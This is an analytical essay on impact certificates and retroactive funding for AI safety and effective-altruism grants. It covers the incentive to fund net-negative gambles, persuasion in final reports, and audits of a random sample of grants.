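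In the 2024 round, five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying certificates a year later. According to Manifund, they would treat each certificate like a new application that was certain to succeed. However, Astral Codex Ten set aside no money for this and planned to let the certificates compete with new proposals. A year later, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* still listed how to judge them as an unresolved question. One option was to "just wing it", and another was to trick evaluators into thinking that a finished project was a new one. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed. Investors' returns therefore depend on the funder as well as on the project, and nobody seems to have published what investors in the 2024 round got back.

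Legal obstacles may also explain why so few people invested. A lawyer told Astral Codex Ten that certificates were unregistered securities, which in the United States would limit buyers to people earning more than about $200,000 a year. The lawyer also said that buying them would never be tax-deductible.

Manifund rated its 2023 certificate work 7 out of 10, but a few months later it was less excited and still hadn't found a case where certificates had improved funding decisions. In the round for Manifold users, the best projects had received no money at the start, so the investors had contributed nothing to them. No certificate market for AI safety seems to be running in 2026. *What happened to impact markets* suggests replacing certificates with ordinary shares. AI safety groups would set up as companies, small funders would buy shares in them, and large funders such as Coefficient Giving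 would pay the companies prizes for good work. This would avoid inventing a new financial instrument, but the large funders would still have to promise the prizes.

### When harm costs nothing

A certificate can't be worth less than zero. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $100,000 worth of good or $150,000 worth of harm. Its expected value is 0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $150,000 = −$25,000, so nobody should fund it. But if a funder will pay $100,000 for a success and nobody has to pay for the harm, the certificate is worth 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000 to its backers, who would therefore be willing to put up $30,000 to fund the project.

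*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a critique from 2022, argues that this risk is especially serious for work on catastrophes, where projects can spread dangerous information or intensify competition between AI companies. Ordinary grants have the same problem, because a bad project needs only one funder who misjudges it. The problem is milder with grants because the funder has a reason to consider the harm beforehand, whereas a profit-seeking investor doesn't.

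Funders could refuse to pay for a lucky success if the project was a bad bet when it started. This works only if investors expect nearly every funder to refuse. If five possible buyers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of paying anyway, the chance that at least one pays is 67 per cent. The certificate is then worth about 34, still more than the project's cost of 30. Hindsight also makes a successful gamble look safer than it was. And the funder again has to judge a project's prospects, a job it hoped to leave to investors.

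One version of the rule would pay whichever is lower, the actual benefit or the benefit that people should have expected beforehand. Applied literally, it would badly underpay good long shots. A project with a 10 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 1,000 has an expected benefit of 100, but its backers would get only 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so their expected payment would be just 10. It would be better to use the expected benefit as a pass-or-fail test and pay the full actual benefit of any project that passes.

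Commenters on the critique proposed two ways to make backers pay for harm. The first was a deposit that the funder could destroy if the project did damage. In the example, a deposit of 150 would bring the backers' expected profit, before costs, down to the project's true value of −25. The second was insurance against the harm. A fair premium of 75 would also bring their expected profit to −25, and the insurer would have a reason to estimate the risk carefully. Either could work for modest harms that a trusted panel can measure. But no deposit or insurer could cover a catastrophe, and honest founders without savings would struggle to pay even for modest cover.

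Letting sceptics bet against a certificate wouldn't help. As one commenter pointed out, a harmful project with a 10 per cent chance of earning $1 million is worth $100,000 to an investor, so anyone who bets that the price is too high will lose money on average.

Impact Markets, a marketplace that ran a small prize round for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, replied that prizes have always rewarded lucky gambles without routinely causing catastrophes. This is somewhat reassuring about small prizes, but the temptation to gamble grows with the size of the prize. Impact Markets was also ready to delete risky certificates and cap the value of the rest. A cap of 40 would make the certificate in the example worth only 20, less than the project costs. It would also remove the large rewards that are supposed to attract investors to long shots.

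### Persuasion in the final report

Payment after the fact removes some opportunities to exaggerate. Two years into the interpretability researcher's project, the funder can see whether her method works on large models and whether anyone has turned it into a tool for auditors, so she can no longer inflate the chances of either. The other three steps, from a law requiring audits to an averted catastrophe, are as uncertain as before. Using 90 per cent instead of 70 per cent for each of them still roughly doubles her estimated impact.

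Paying after the fact can still involve a lot of guesswork, as it did for the most profitable project in the 2023 trial. Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, planned workshops on rationality and effective altruism for about ten students, and 60 came. Alexander estimated the project's value by assuming that 5 per cent of the students over three years would become committed, that half of those would have done so anyway, and that one of the rest would donate a tenth of their income for life while another took a useful job. He got about $100,000, but noticed that such reasoning would make all education and movement-building grants look far better than any other kind, and the judges settled on $7,500. They knew how many students had come but had to guess what those students would do later, as any funder of an upskilling grant does.

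In another project in the same trial, David Rhys-Bernard collected 25,000 forecasts about the effects of seven randomised experiments and found that forecasters strongly overestimate how closely long-run results follow short-run ones. If retroactive funders do the same, they will overpay for quick and visible successes.

Judges looking at the same record can disagree widely. Four of the five judges put a low value on an unfinished impact market for Indian journalism, while the fifth valued it at $50,000. The median was $1,000. An applicant who can't persuade a funder beforehand may therefore still gain a lot by writing a persuasive final report. If certificates became valuable, investors would also have a reason to lobby. Astral Codex Ten compares the worst case to defence contractors' soft influence over the American military.

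Payment after the fact also favours people who can afford to wait. Someone with savings can work for a year in the hope of a prize, but someone without savings has to sell her certificate to investors first, which takes a convincing forecast. At least those investors lose their own money if they believe an exaggeration, unlike the 24 volunteers Manifund recruited in 2024, who each invested $500 of a donor's money and could only give any profit to charity.

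Certificates don't always help modest applicants either. Morawski sold his entire certificate for $300, so the whole $7,500 went to his investor, though Alexander offered to cover some of his other expenses. But a retroactive funder can reward benefits that an honest applicant never thought to promise. For example, a funder could have paid Van Nostrand afterwards for the effect of her post about iron, which she couldn't have forecast.

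Paying the full value of results would also be expensive. One reviewer of Astral Codex Ten's plans mentioned an AI safety researcher who earned an ordinary six-figure salary, but whose work large foundations might value at $10 million a year. If funders had to pay the full value, they could spend more than ten times as much for the same work.

### Following up a random sample

A cheaper reform would keep ordinary grants but pay outsiders to review some of them afterward. The outsiders would choose the grants at random, compare the results with what the applicants had claimed, and publish the findings. Sempere's review did something similar for one group of grants, but no AI safety funder seems to do it regularly.

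Random choice matters because grantees with good news are probably quicker to report it. When Astral Codex Ten asked its grantees for updates in 2025, many didn't answer, and many said the request had gone to their spam folders (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2025). The grantees wrote the published updates themselves.

Following up on a sample of grants would cost little. If each follow-up took 20 hours at $75 an hour, it would cost $1,500. Checking 30 of the 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2022 and early 2023 would then have cost $45,000, less than 0.4 per cent of the money it gave out. If 60 per cent of those 30 grants had produced what the applicants promised, the share for all 327 would probably be within 17 percentage points of that. Checking 100 would have cost $150,000 and narrowed the margin to about eight points.

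A sample of 30 grants wouldn't deter much exaggeration, because each grantee would have only a 9 per cent chance of being checked. In the earlier example, an applicant who expected to apply again was deterred only when the risk of being caught reached about one in five. To reach that level, the fund would have had to check at least 65 grants and catch every exaggeration in them.

The main benefit would be information that funders now lack about whether indirect claims fall further short than direct ones, and how much to discount each kind. If indirect proposals that evaluators rated one point higher turned out only 0.2 points better on average, the right weight for each rated point would be 0.2, whether the shortfall came from exaggeration, sincere optimism or the winner's curse. Even 100 follow-ups would give only a rough figure, and it would cover only the early steps in each theory of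 impact. But unlike the price of a certificate, a follow-up can record that a project did harm.

Some grantees would object to the loss of privacy, presumably including the 52 who asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants. Leaving them out would distort the results, especially for policy work, but naming a beginner whose first project failed could damage her career. The fund could show the reviewers everything in confidence and publish only totals for each kind of grant, once there were enough grants of that kind to hide the individuals. Outsiders couldn't check the reviewers' judgements from totals alone, so a second reviewer could score some of the same files separately, and the fund could publish how often the two agreed.

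Applicants should know about the follow-up before they accept the money. When the fund opens the round, it should also set aside money for the follow-up and announce a date for publishing the results. Otherwise the results may never appear, as seems to have happened with the Long-Term Future Fund's planned evaluation of its upskilling grants.
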